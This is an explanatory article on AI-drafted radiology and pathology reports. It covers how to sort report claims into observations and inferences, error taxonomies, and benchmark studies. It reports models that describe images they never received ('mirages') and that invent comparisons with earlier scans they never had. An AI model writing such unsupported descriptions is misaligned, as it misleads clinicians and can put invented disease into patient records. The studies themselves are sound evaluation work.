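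In a comparison, often only one word depends on the earlier scan. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) gives the example of a "stable 7 mm solid right upper lobe pulmonary nodule". The size, texture and location are observations. "Stable" is a context statement, and it also relies on the assumption that both scans show the same nodule and used techniques similar enough to compare.

Some words that seem to describe only the current image also depend on earlier ones. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) used 500 chest X-ray studies from Stanford that radiologists had labeled in two ways. Five radiologists had labeled the images without any history, and another had labeled the written impressions without seeing the images. In 49 studies, the impression was labeled positive for edema but the image was not. A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed some of them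 to phrases such as "decreased pulmonary edema". The original radiologist knew from earlier films that there had been edema and was describing what remained, which was too faint for the image readers to identify. An assistant without those earlier films would have a weaker basis even for "edema".

### RadGraph: labels for certainty and links for reasoning

Nobody can sort thousands of reports by hand, so developers use annotation schemes that software can learn. Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, describe one of the best known. An annotator marks each relevant word or phrase as anatomy or as an observation, and marks each observation as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The annotator then connects them with three relations: "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". For "opacity in the right lower lobe, possibly pneumonia", the result would look like this:

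- "opacity" (definitely present) is *located at* "lobe", which "right" and "lower" *modify*
- "opacity" is *suggestive of* "pneumonia" (uncertain)

Marking presence or absence separately is worthwhile because software that relies on similarity could easily confuse "effusion" with "no effusion". In *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions*, the text-processing model gave a finding and its denial a median similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.55 for two different findings.

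RadGraph uses "observation" more broadly than the procedure above, to cover visual features, disease processes and diagnoses, so "pneumonia" stated without hedging becomes an observation that is definitely present. The three levels record how sure the writer sounded. Only the "suggestive of" relation can record that one claim supports another, and only when the report contains both claims. Jain and colleagues' trained model found 170,992 such links in 220,763 reports from MIMIC-CXR, fewer than one per report.

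Those links are also the hardest part to annotate consistently. Two radiologists independently annotated 100 test reports, half from Boston and half from Stanford. Their agreement was measured with the F1 score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical annotations. For "suggestive of" links, it was 0.83 on the Boston reports and 0.59 on the Stanford ones, the lowest of the three relations in both sets. For definitely absent observations, it was above 0.95 in both. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, since a link counts as a match only if both radiologists marked exactly the same words at each end.

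The scheme leaves out the history and comparison sections, so it has no label for context statements. A developer could use RadGraph to extract the claims and the stated links, but would still have to apply steps 2 to 4.

### Diagnostic pathways and why they run one way

When a report gives a diagnosis without its basis, a reviewer has to work out which observations would have supported it. Lunguage++, a dataset by Rabaey and colleagues, helps with this. Two radiologists, an oncologist and an AI researcher broke 14 common chest X-ray diagnoses into sub-findings that they expect to see more than 80% of the time when the diagnosis is present. They organized these into 33 pathways because a disease can look different depending on its form or the patient's position. Fluid around the lung, for example, collects at the bottom when the patient stands and spreads out when the patient lies down.

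| Diagnosis | Expected on the X-ray | Expected from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lobar pneumonia | Consolidation | Fever |
| Alveolar pulmonary edema | Consolidation, pleural effusion | |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Opacity, loss of volume | |
| Congestive heart failure | Enlarged heart, pulmonary edema | Shortness of breath |

The pathways for lobar pneumonia and alveolar edema both include consolidation. Fever distinguishes lobar pneumonia, so these experts treated pneumonia as a conclusion that needs context.

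The team's software uses the pathways to fill in what reports leave out. Starting from "congestive heart failure", it adds pulmonary edema, then consolidation, then opacity. Across the dataset it added 4,761 sub-findings to the original 14,049.

The software expands a diagnosis only when a report states it as present, because "no pneumonia" does not imply "no opacity". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 patients have pneumonia and 18 of those have an opacity, while 24 of the other 80 also have one. Pneumonia then predicts an opacity 90% of the time, but only 18 of the 42 patients with an opacity, or 43%, have pneumonia. Of the 80 patients without pneumonia, 24 (30%) still have an opacity, and an assistant that turned "no pneumonia" into "clear lungs" would be wrong about all 24.

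A sub-finding that software has deduced from a diagnosis is an inference, because the software adds it without checking the image. The software also gives it the same probability as the diagnosis. If pneumonia is 40% likely according to a report, the opacity gets 40% too, even if the radiologist could see it plainly. Rabaey and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification and recommend checking sub-findings against the images in future versions. Until then, the pathways are useful in step 4 as a list of what to look for.

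### How often radiologists hedge each term

If radiologists hedged their inferences and stated their observations flatly, a program could sort claims by looking for hedges. Rabaey and colleagues counted hedges for each term, which allows a rough test of whether radiologists do this. The last column below, calculated from those counts, leaves out flat denials such as "no pneumonia".

| Term | Mentions | Hedged | Hedged, without flat denials |
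|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 439 | 48.7% | 87% |
| Atelectasis | 674 | 37.8% | 38% |
| Pulmonary edema | 618 | 16.5% | 28% |
| Consolidation | 483 | 15.9% | 46% |
| Pleural effusion | 1,351 | 13.8% | 27% |
| Congestive heart failure | 55 | 10.9% | 21% |
| Cardiomegaly | 320 | 2.2% | 2% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 908 | 1.2% | 20% |

Radiologists don't consistently hedge more when a statement goes further beyond the image. Overall, they hedged pneumonia, an inference, about half the time, and hardly ever hedged pneumothorax or cardiomegaly, which they can largely see. But most of the pneumothorax mentions are routine denials. Excluding those denials, radiologists hedged pneumothorax about as often as congestive heart failure, which goes much further beyond the image. They also hedged consolidation more often than edema, although edema is more of an inference.

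Pneumonia stands out because radiologists asserted it without a hedge in only 32 of 439 mentions. An assistant that regularly writes "right lower lobe pneumonia" without a hedge is therefore more confident than the radiologists in this sample. For the other terms, hedging probably also depends on how many other explanations are possible and what the radiologist already knew about the patient. The sample comes from one hospital and is small for some terms, and some of the hedged mentions lean toward absence, such as "less likely pneumonia". Hedges indicate how sure the writer was, but they don't show what the claim depends on.

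### Is there a line between seeing and inferring?

A radiologist might object that nobody reads an X-ray this way, because experts can recognize a typical pneumonia at a glance and describe the gray patch afterward. Descriptive words can also include inferences. Bankier and colleagues classify "air bronchogram" as a descriptor, their label for terms that don't imply a diagnosis. Yet they define it as air-filled airways within lung that has lost some or all of its air, and say it implies that the airways closer to the windpipe are open. Even "opacity in the right lower lung" assumes that the shadow is in the lung, although on a single frontal film it could come from something on the skin.

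The objection is right about how experts see, but the procedure depends on how someone else could show that a word was wrong, not on how the radiologist arrived at it. Even if a radiologist sees pneumonia instantly, a CT scan or the course of the illness can still prove that it was something else.

The objection does rule out a sharp line, because some descriptive terms are much easier to check than others. In *Variability in the interpretation of chest radiographs for the diagnosis of pneumonia* (2012), six radiologists read the same X-rays of 100 children without any history. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree:

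| Term | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Alveolar infiltrate | 0.69 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.45 |
| Air bronchograms | 0.32 |
| Interstitial infiltrate | 0.14 |

All six radiologists gave the same answer about alveolar infiltrate on 72 of the 100 films, but about interstitial infiltrate on only 27. The difference probably has something to do with the World Health Organization definitions they used. An alveolar infiltrate was a dense or fluffy opacity filling part or all of a lobe or lung. An interstitial infiltrate was a lacy pattern in both lungs, but the term also covered minor patches and small areas of collapse. A precise visual definition can therefore make even "infiltrate" fairly easy to check. Missing clinical history doesn't seem to explain the low agreement. The same radiologists reread the films six months later with the clinical information, and *Impact of clinical history on chest radiograph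 interpretation* (2012) reports no substantial effect on their agreement.

A graded scale fits this evidence better than two boxes:

- A reader can settle the claim by pointing or measuring: "opacity", "7 mm", the position of a catheter tip.
- A reader can settle it with agreed visual criteria, though some readers will differ: "consolidation", "pleural effusion", "air bronchograms".
- The image shows signs, but they have several possible causes: "edema".
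- The image can't settle it: "pneumonia", and even more so "bacterial pneumonia".

The line between observation and inference is best drawn where a statement goes beyond the visual criteria. A department can test a doubtful term by asking several of its radiologists whether it applies to the same films, without showing them the patients' histories. If they rarely agree, the assistant shouldn't present the term as an observation. But high agreement isn't enough to make a term an observation, because six radiologists could all call a film pneumonia and be wrong, and they would need evidence from outside the image to find out.

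### Writing the impression without the image

If the impression consists mostly of inferences from the findings, an expert should be able to write it without seeing the image. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The More, The Better?*, asked two medical experts with more than 20 years of experience whether this was possible for 100 chest X-ray reports. On average, they said yes for 94% of the reports from MIMIC-CXR and 88% of those from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. In the other reports, the impression contained a diagnosis that the findings didn't give enough information to support. The experts could see the finished impression and didn't have to write one themselves, which may have made the task look easier than it is. They also pointed out that both collections lack the imaging request.

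The models behaved similarly. Sim and colleagues trained several to write the impression from both the findings and the image, and the scores barely changed when the team replaced the image with a black rectangle. The team also removed key sentences from the findings so that only the image contained the missing information. On these cases, one model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 28 out of 100 for getting the diagnoses right after ordinary training, and 38 when the researchers first trained only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, and then the language model.

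An assistant that writes its impression from its own findings could carry an error forward without checking the image again. If the findings wrongly mention an effusion and the impression repeats it, their agreement is not further evidence of an effusion. When a diagnosis appears in the impression but not in the findings, a reviewer has to ask where it came from.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant drafts the six sentences below for the patient with a cough and a fever. It has a standard frontal X-ray, last year's X-ray and the referral, which mentions the fever.

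| Sentence | Labels | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "New opacity in the right lower lung." | "Opacity": observation. "New": context statement. | A reader can point to the opacity. Only last year's X-ray can show that it is new. |
| 2. "Air bronchograms are visible within it." | Observation | A reader can look for the dark branching airways, although some readers will disagree. |
| 3. "The heart is 16 cm wide and mildly enlarged." | Both claims: observation | A reader can repeat the measurement and compare it with the width of the chest, here 30 cm. On a bedside film, "enlarged" would be less secure. |
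| 4. "No pleural effusion seen." | Observation | "Seen" limits the claim to the image. A small amount of fluid could still be hidden. |
| 5. "Mild interstitial edema." | Inference | Fluid is one explanation for fine lines in the lung, but the draft doesn't mention any lines. |
| 6. "Right lower lobe pneumonia, probably bacterial given the fever." | "Pneumonia" and "bacterial": inferences. "Fever": context statement. | The opacity and the air bronchograms support pneumonia without proving it. The draft bases "bacterial" on the fever, which comes from the referral. |

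The six sentences contain five observations, three inferences and two context statements. Sentence 5 needs the most attention because it is an inference with no stated basis. The radiologist should look for the lines, then add them to the draft if they are present or delete the mention of edema if they are not. "Pneumonia" has support but no hedge, since "probably" applies only to "bacterial". The radiologist could change it to "probable pneumonia" without changing its label.

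## How assistants come to report what they did not see

A statement can be correctly labeled as an observation and still have no basis in the image. An assistant may write "opacity in the right lower lung" after misreading a normal shadow, because the referral mentioned a cough and a fever, or without receiving an X-ray at all.

### Errors of seeing and errors of interpretation

Radiologists divide their mistakes into perceptual and interpretive errors. A perceptual error is missing a visible abnormality or reporting one that isn't there. An interpretive error is seeing the abnormality but misjudging what it means. If the patient with the cough and fever has pneumonia, a radiologist who overlooks the opacity makes a perceptual error, while one who describes it accurately but calls it a collapsed lobe makes an interpretive error.

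Separating observations from inferences helps mainly with interpretive errors. A doctor who reads "opacity, probably collapse" can accept the opacity and question the collapse. If the assistant never mentions the opacity, this separation won't help, and someone has to look at the image to catch the omission.

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, applied this division to AI models. Their benchmark has 50 difficult cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image without any history. They chose cases in which the image alone was enough for one definite diagnosis. Radiologists and cognitive psychologists then read the reasoning that the models had written and sorted the mistakes, adapting schemes devised for human radiologists. Their examples come from GPT-5, the most accurate model in the test:

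| Error | Group | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | Perceptual | Missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower ureter into the bladder |
| Over-detection | Perceptual | Reported many cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Wrong location | Perceptual | Recognized a cyst in the chest but didn't place it in the right atrium of the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Interpretive | Noticed a raised collarbone, a sign of dislocation at the top of the shoulder, but diagnosed a dislocation of the main shoulder joint |
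| Premature conclusion | Interpretive | Settled on the wrong brain disease after noticing only that part of the brainstem looked abnormal |
| Contradiction | Communication | Described overinflated lungs, then called the chest X-ray normal |

In the ureterocele case, GPT-5 diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. That is a reasonable conclusion from kidneys full of cysts, so a reader who checked only the reasoning would have found little wrong with it.

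Datta and colleagues describe perceptual errors as prevalent, especially under-detection, but don't report how often each type occurred. Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, did count. Their benchmark, Neural-MedBench, contains 120 neurology cases with scans, histories and clinical notes. Two neurologists independently classified the main error in 100 randomly chosen wrong answers, with a kappa of 0.82:

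- Reasoning failure, 51%: the model described the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.
- Perceptual failure, 27%: the model missed or misread something in the image.
- Visual hallucination, 13%: the model reported a finding that wasn't in the input.
- Knowledge gap, 9%: the model lacked the medical knowledge that the case required.

With 100 answers, the 51% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, but the lead over perceptual failures is too large to be likely due to chance. Still, perceptual failures and hallucinations both give the reader a wrong observation, and together they account for 40% of the wrong answers.

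Jing and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *RadSight*. They began with a model that overlooked abnormalities when it wrote CT reports, then made the task easier, first asking whether a particular disease was present and then asking about basic features such as a lesion's location and size. Existing models often failed at each step.

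Their benchmark, Perception-Bench, extends this approach to 1.13 million samples. Eight existing models scored 27 to 41 out of 100 on questions about lesion features. In pairs of patients where only one had a given abnormality, the models ranked the affected patient higher only 54% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Liu and colleagues also trained their own model in stages. Adding a stage on lesion features and locations raised a score for the clinical accuracy of its CT reports from 15.9 to 26.2 out of 100. This suggests that poor perception had been making the reports less accurate, although the stage also added 4.6 million training examples. The eight existing models were fairly small, with four to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), so the largest models may score differently.

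| | Jing and colleagues | Datta and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Scans with history and notes | One image, no history | X-rays and CT scans |
| Choice of cases | Complex diagnoses; trivial cases removed | Hard diagnoses that the image alone can settle | Public collections, with questions built from reports and marked regions |
| Measurement | Main error in 100 wrong answers | Types of error, without counts | Scores on six tasks, from lesion features to full reports |

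The studies' designs explain much of the disagreement. Jing and colleagues selected cases that require a doctor to combine several kinds of evidence, which gives a model more opportunities to combine them badly. The RadLE cases include no history, so more depends on reading the image. Perception-Bench shows that the models perform poorly on simple visual questions, but it doesn't classify errors, so it can't show what share of their wrong diagnoses results from this.

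A share of errors is also different from an error rate. If a model made one reasoning mistake in 1,000 reports and no other mistakes, reasoning mistakes would make up 100% of its errors. None of these figures shows how often an assistant would make mistakes on routine chest X-rays, or what kind they would be.

AI models' accuracy on RadLE has risen quickly. In the original 2025 test, board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% on the same 50 cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The lab has since released RadLE 2.0, which has 200 cases. In this version, models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 and can answer "I don't know".

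The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best of 16 models still scored below human experts on the new version, earning 758 of 2,000 points to the experts' 988.7. These scores can't be compared with the earlier percentages because they depend on confidence as well as accuracy.

### Comparisons with scans the assistant never had

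When an assistant misreads a shadow, the error is about something in the image. But assistants also write "unchanged" without an earlier scan to compare, a habit they learn from the reports of radiologists who had one.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that 43.0% of the reports its model generated referred to earlier exams that the model had never received. Deleting sentences with such references from the training reports and retraining the model reduced the invented references by 99.8%, but also lowered a clinical accuracy score by 4.0%.

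Removing comparisons with earlier images from training reports can change what a model's reports claim. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (2022) compares two models' reports on the same X-ray. The report from the model trained on ordinary reports described the heart size and the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) as "stable". The report from the model trained without comparisons described them as "overall unremarkable", apart from mild congestion and fluid. An enlarged heart can be stable, so "unremarkable" adds a claim about the current image.

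Comparisons with earlier exams also make up a large part of some reports. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used GPT-4 to label each line by whether none, part or all of it depended on an earlier exam, then to rewrite the partly dependent lines and remove the fully dependent ones. In some reports, this removed the entire findings or impression section.

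Another approach is to give the model the context that the radiologist had. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* compares two versions of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model. Researchers trained one version on single images. They trained the other with additional views, the reason for the exam, the technique and any earlier exams. They then tested both without this context and counted the reports that contained comparisons:

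| Section | Trained without context | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings (2,668 reports) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Impression (3,955 reports) | 43.8% | 25.8% |

The second version could probably learn when radiologists write "unchanged" because its input included the earlier exam. Nothing in the first version's input explained the word, so it probably learned only how often to use it. The remedy was incomplete, since the better version still wrote a comparison in about a quarter of its impressions. Impressions probably contain more comparisons because referring doctors often want to know whether a patient is getting better or worse.

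The counts are approximate because they come from a program that searched for 33 words and phrases, including "new", "stable" and "increased". It would flag "increased lung markings", which may describe only the current image, and miss "again seen". Some of the patients had earlier exams that the test withheld from the model, so a comparison could have been true by luck, but the model would still have had no basis for it.

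A hospital that buys an assistant trained with context would also need to supply that context in daily use. On one set of test cases, MedGemma scored 40.2 out of 100 for the accuracy of its findings when it had no context, 40.6 when it had context only in training, and 43.4 when it had context in both training and testing.

One report in the collection describes air around the right lung as "new from prior exam" in a patient who has had fluid drained from the chest. The comparison suggests that the drainage needle may have injured the lung. If an assistant added "new" out of habit, the report would suggest this complication without evidence.

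### Describing an image that isn't there

In a mirage, the current image is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect as an answer that describes a nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption.

A mirage is a model's description of an image it never received, even if everything in the description turns out to be true. It differs from a hallucination, in which a model adds unsupported details to a task that is otherwise real, for example by reporting a nodule that isn't on the chest X-ray it was given. Suppose the X-ray of a patient with a cough and fever fails to reach the assistant, which writes "right lower lobe opacity" anyway, and the opacity is there. A radiologist who opens the X-ray will find it and may approve the draft without realizing that the assistant never had the image.

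To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them without the images. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, license plates and paintings. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 then judged each response, counting it as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

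The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google; and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. On average across the categories, they confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a report with separate findings and impression sections. It described a normal heart and clear lungs and concluded that there was no acute abnormality. The sorting procedure would classify most of those findings as observations.

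A common instruction made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models acknowledged missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the direct connections that developers use. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" raised the mirage rates in the apps to similar levels. Hospital software could easily send such a line automatically, even when the image has failed to load.

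The descriptions also leaned toward disease. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached and asked it for a description and a final diagnosis. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology image and a photograph of a mole. Diseases, taken together, were much more common than "normal" or refusals to diagnose, although those two were among the most common individual answers. The diseases included heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and other cancers.

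This part of the study used one model and a prompt that asked for a diagnosis, so it doesn't establish how often other assistants would invent disease. But a bias toward disease is plausible, because people tend to publish and discuss medical images that show something wrong. The bias also means that a failed upload wouldn't reliably produce a normal report that a doctor might recognize as a default.

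### High scores without images

Models can also answer many test questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions with images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without the images and 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 67%.

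Across six image benchmarks, each of four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of its accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

These scores include lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing would give 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% from the text alone, which is 23.9 points above chance. With the images as well, it scored 45.5 points above chance, so the ratio of the two gains is 52%. Guessing matters even more on yes-or-no questions, which make up the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 63%. The high medical scores therefore partly reflect the format of the questions, but guessing can't explain all of GPT-5.1's text-only score.

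The rest comes from the text. A question may describe symptoms that suggest the answer, and its wrong options may be implausible. The questions may also have been in the models' training data.

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could perform using such clues. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. They then tested it on questions it hadn't seen. It outperformed all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

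The text-only model had learned how the benchmark's questions and correct answers are usually written, not how to read X-rays. The radiologists had no comparable practice, so the result shows a flaw in the benchmark and is not evidence that the model could replace them.

Benchmark designers often look for such flaws by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses many of them. With that instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic test, the model did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

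Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as if it has an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The instruction to guess may also have changed the answers some other way. They acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism. In either case, the guessing test underestimates how many questions a model can answer without seeing the image.

Their own remedy is a procedure called B-Clean:

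1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. Test the models on the remaining questions, this time with the images.

Asadi and colleagues cleaned three benchmarks. Cleaning MedXpertQA-MM for three models left 514 of its 2,000 questions. GPT-5.1, given the images, scored 41.1% on those questions, down from 65.5% on the full set. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

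B-Clean also removes many sound questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one of them would be right on about 49% of the questions, even if every question required its image. B-Clean removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, and luck could explain much of that. The questions that remain may also be unusually misleading. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

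None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. A doctor who can guess the diagnosis from the history will still look at the X-ray and may change the diagnosis because of it. There is also evidence that models use images. On the cleaned version of MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 scored about twice the guessing rate on questions that no model had answered without the images.

AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from the text alone and 72% with the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 improved significantly when they had the images.

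The results show that neither a correct answer nor a convincing description proves that the model used the image. That also weakens the finding that 51% of wrong answers on Neural-MedBench were reasoning failures. The neurologists classified a wrong answer as a reasoning failure when the model had described the image features correctly. But the cases came with histories and notes, so the model may have inferred some of those features from the text. For example, it might infer from weakness in the left arm that the damage is on the right side of the brain. Testing the model on the same cases without the image and comparing its answers would help to identify these inferences, and an audit can include the same test.

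### Signs of mirages inside models

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for something like a mirage in models that do have the image. They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, the same questions with and without the accompanying images. They labeled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labeled its response to the same question with the image "non-mirage-like".

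Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input). They used activations from runs in which the model had the image. To keep the probes from relying on differences in topic, they paired rewordings of the same question about the same image that had led to different labels.

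On VQA-RAD, the basic probes chose the right label 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the responses was right 62% and 59% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about mirage-like behavior that this classifier did not extract from the text.

A second type of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and it was right about 96% to 97% of the time. This accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the labels also came from comparing runs with and without the image, so the probe's input contained much of the information that defined the labels.

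Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text without using visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. Their evidence is indirect. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the mirage-like responses were to questions that a person would need the image to answer, compared with about half on MedXpertQA. The probes also worked better on VQA-RAD, possibly because one kind of mirage dominated there and the two were mixed elsewhere. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

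The label "mirage-like" can wrongly apply to answers that are grounded in the image. Suppose a question mentions a cough, a fever and crackling sounds in the right lower chest, and the X-ray shows an opacity there. A model that uses the X-ray properly may give the same answer it would have guessed from the text, and its answer would still receive the label.

### Later models and wrong images

*Hearsay* (2026) repeated part of the mirage study on three later models, including GPT-5.4 and a version of Claude. The models still produced diagnoses without the image they were supposed to be reading, and the diagnoses changed with the demographic details in the prompt.

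The wording of the request could matter just as much. With no image attached, Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when the prompt mentioned a "skin mole" but refused every time when it mentioned a "skin lesion". GPT-5.4 gave the same category of diagnosis with either wording. A buyer who tried only "skin lesion" would have concluded that Claude handles missing images well.

*Hearsay* also describes a "hedged mirage", in which the model writes that the image is missing but still enters a disease in a separate diagnosis field. In the condition where demographic details made the most difference, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses were of this kind. A doctor who read the text would notice the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would add the invented disease to the patient's record.

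An image can also be blank or belong to someone else. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models with blank, noisy and unrelated images. In its basic setup, the prompt asks for a direct answer without explanation, or only a letter for multiple-choice questions. A second model then checks whether the response mentions a missing image or any uncertainty. A model that follows the prompt has little room to mention either, so a high mirage rate in this setup partly measures how closely the model follows instructions.

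Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trace mirages to training that never includes a missing or mismatched image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, they used a more careful test, pairing each question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. Their judge had a caption of the image the model actually received. A response did not count as a mirage if it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image really showed. Ten openly available models, in their original form, still produced mirages for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images.

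Responses that involve a wrong image of the same kind are also hard for people to judge. Two annotators who checked a sample disagreed on 46 of 140 such responses, compared with 13 of 140 that involved a blank image. In a hospital, the equivalent would be another patient's chest X-ray filed under the wrong name. If the assistant reports the opacity that the referral led it to expect, the draft will fit the patient's symptoms and its wording won't reveal the mix-up.

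## Reading pathology slides

An assistant can process a whole chest X-ray at once, but a digitized tissue slide is usually too large, so the software first has to summarize it or pick out parts of it. Even when the assistant is given the right patient's slide, a sentence in its report may describe cells that had little or no effect on what it wrote.

### From stained tissue to one summary

Pathologists call an ordinary slide an H&E slide because hematoxylin colors the cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin colors most other structures pink. They read it at several magnifications. *EviPathBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three: 2.5× to find suspicious areas, 10× to examine tissue arrangement, and 40× to inspect cells and nuclei. "Crowded glands" and "irregular nuclei" are both observations, but a second pathologist has to check each at a different magnification.

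At half a micrometer per pixel, a piece of tissue measuring 20 by 15 mm becomes an image of 1.2 billion pixels. Developers therefore divide the image into tiles, which would number about 18,000 at 256 by 256 pixels each. As with an X-ray, the encoder turns each tile into a list of numbers.

Many systems then combine these lists into a single list for the whole slide. In a common method, attention-based pooling, a small network assigns each tile a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The summary is the weighted average:

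summary = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is a tile's list of numbers and w is its weight. Suppose 20 of the 18,000 tiles contain cancer. With equal weights, those tiles make up 0.1% of the summary. If the network has learned to weight each cancer tile 1,000 times as heavily as a tile without cancer, they make up 53%.

For such a system, "seeing" a feature means the feature changes the summary in a way the text-writing part can use. The summary doesn't record where the feature was. The weights show which tiles mattered overall, but not which ones led to the word "necrosis". Training doesn't supply that link either, because each report is paired with a whole slide and nobody has matched its words to regions. "Necrosis" is still an observation, since a pathologist can look for dead tissue, but that may mean searching the whole slide.

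### What slide-level report generators write

In a 2025 competition called REG, 24 teams built systems that write reports from slides. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 10,494 pairs of slides and reports, which came from hospitals in five countries and covered seven organs. The organizers rewrote the reports to a template containing the organ, the procedure, the type of tissue or tumor and, where applicable, the grade. They removed details that the slide can't show, such as diagnoses based on the patient's history.

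This cleaning avoids many of the problems with ordinary radiology reports, but it leaves little microscopic description. A typical output for a prostate biopsy gives the cancer type, the Gleason score (a grade based on the pattern of the glands) and the percentage of tissue that is tumor.

The template also kept the organ, which is already on the request form. One system labeled a breast lymphoma "prostate lymphoma", apparently because it selected the organ first and then a diagnosis to fit. It would be safer for software to copy the organ from the form and label it a context statement.

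The percentages the systems reported were unreliable. In one prostate biopsy, 5% of the tissue was tumor. Three systems got the diagnosis and grade right but reported 15%, 50% and 90%. All three still scored about 0.975 out of 1, because the competition's measure compared keywords and overall wording. Four systems that reported no tumor scored about 0.4.

A more recent system, *PlanPath* (2026), matched the reference number exactly on 38.9% of quantitative questions and came within 5 points on 61.1%. These percentages would fit a test of only 18 questions, so they are rough estimates. A percentage in a draft report is an observation, and a pathologist should estimate it again before signing.

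The competition systems also turned doubtful diagnoses into definite ones. They often reported atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth of cells in the milk ducts, as ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer confined to the ducts. The organizers had excluded borderline cases to make the reference reports more reliable, which may have contributed to the problem by giving the systems fewer examples of appropriate doubt.

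Other training collections have the opposite fault, with reports that describe more than the image shows. According to *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025), reports in one public collection often draw on several slides and special stains, while the model receives a single H&E slide. The model's developers tried to filter out such cases but still trained it on some descriptions of tissue that wasn't in the image. Radiology models have a similar problem when they learn to write "unchanged" without an earlier scan.

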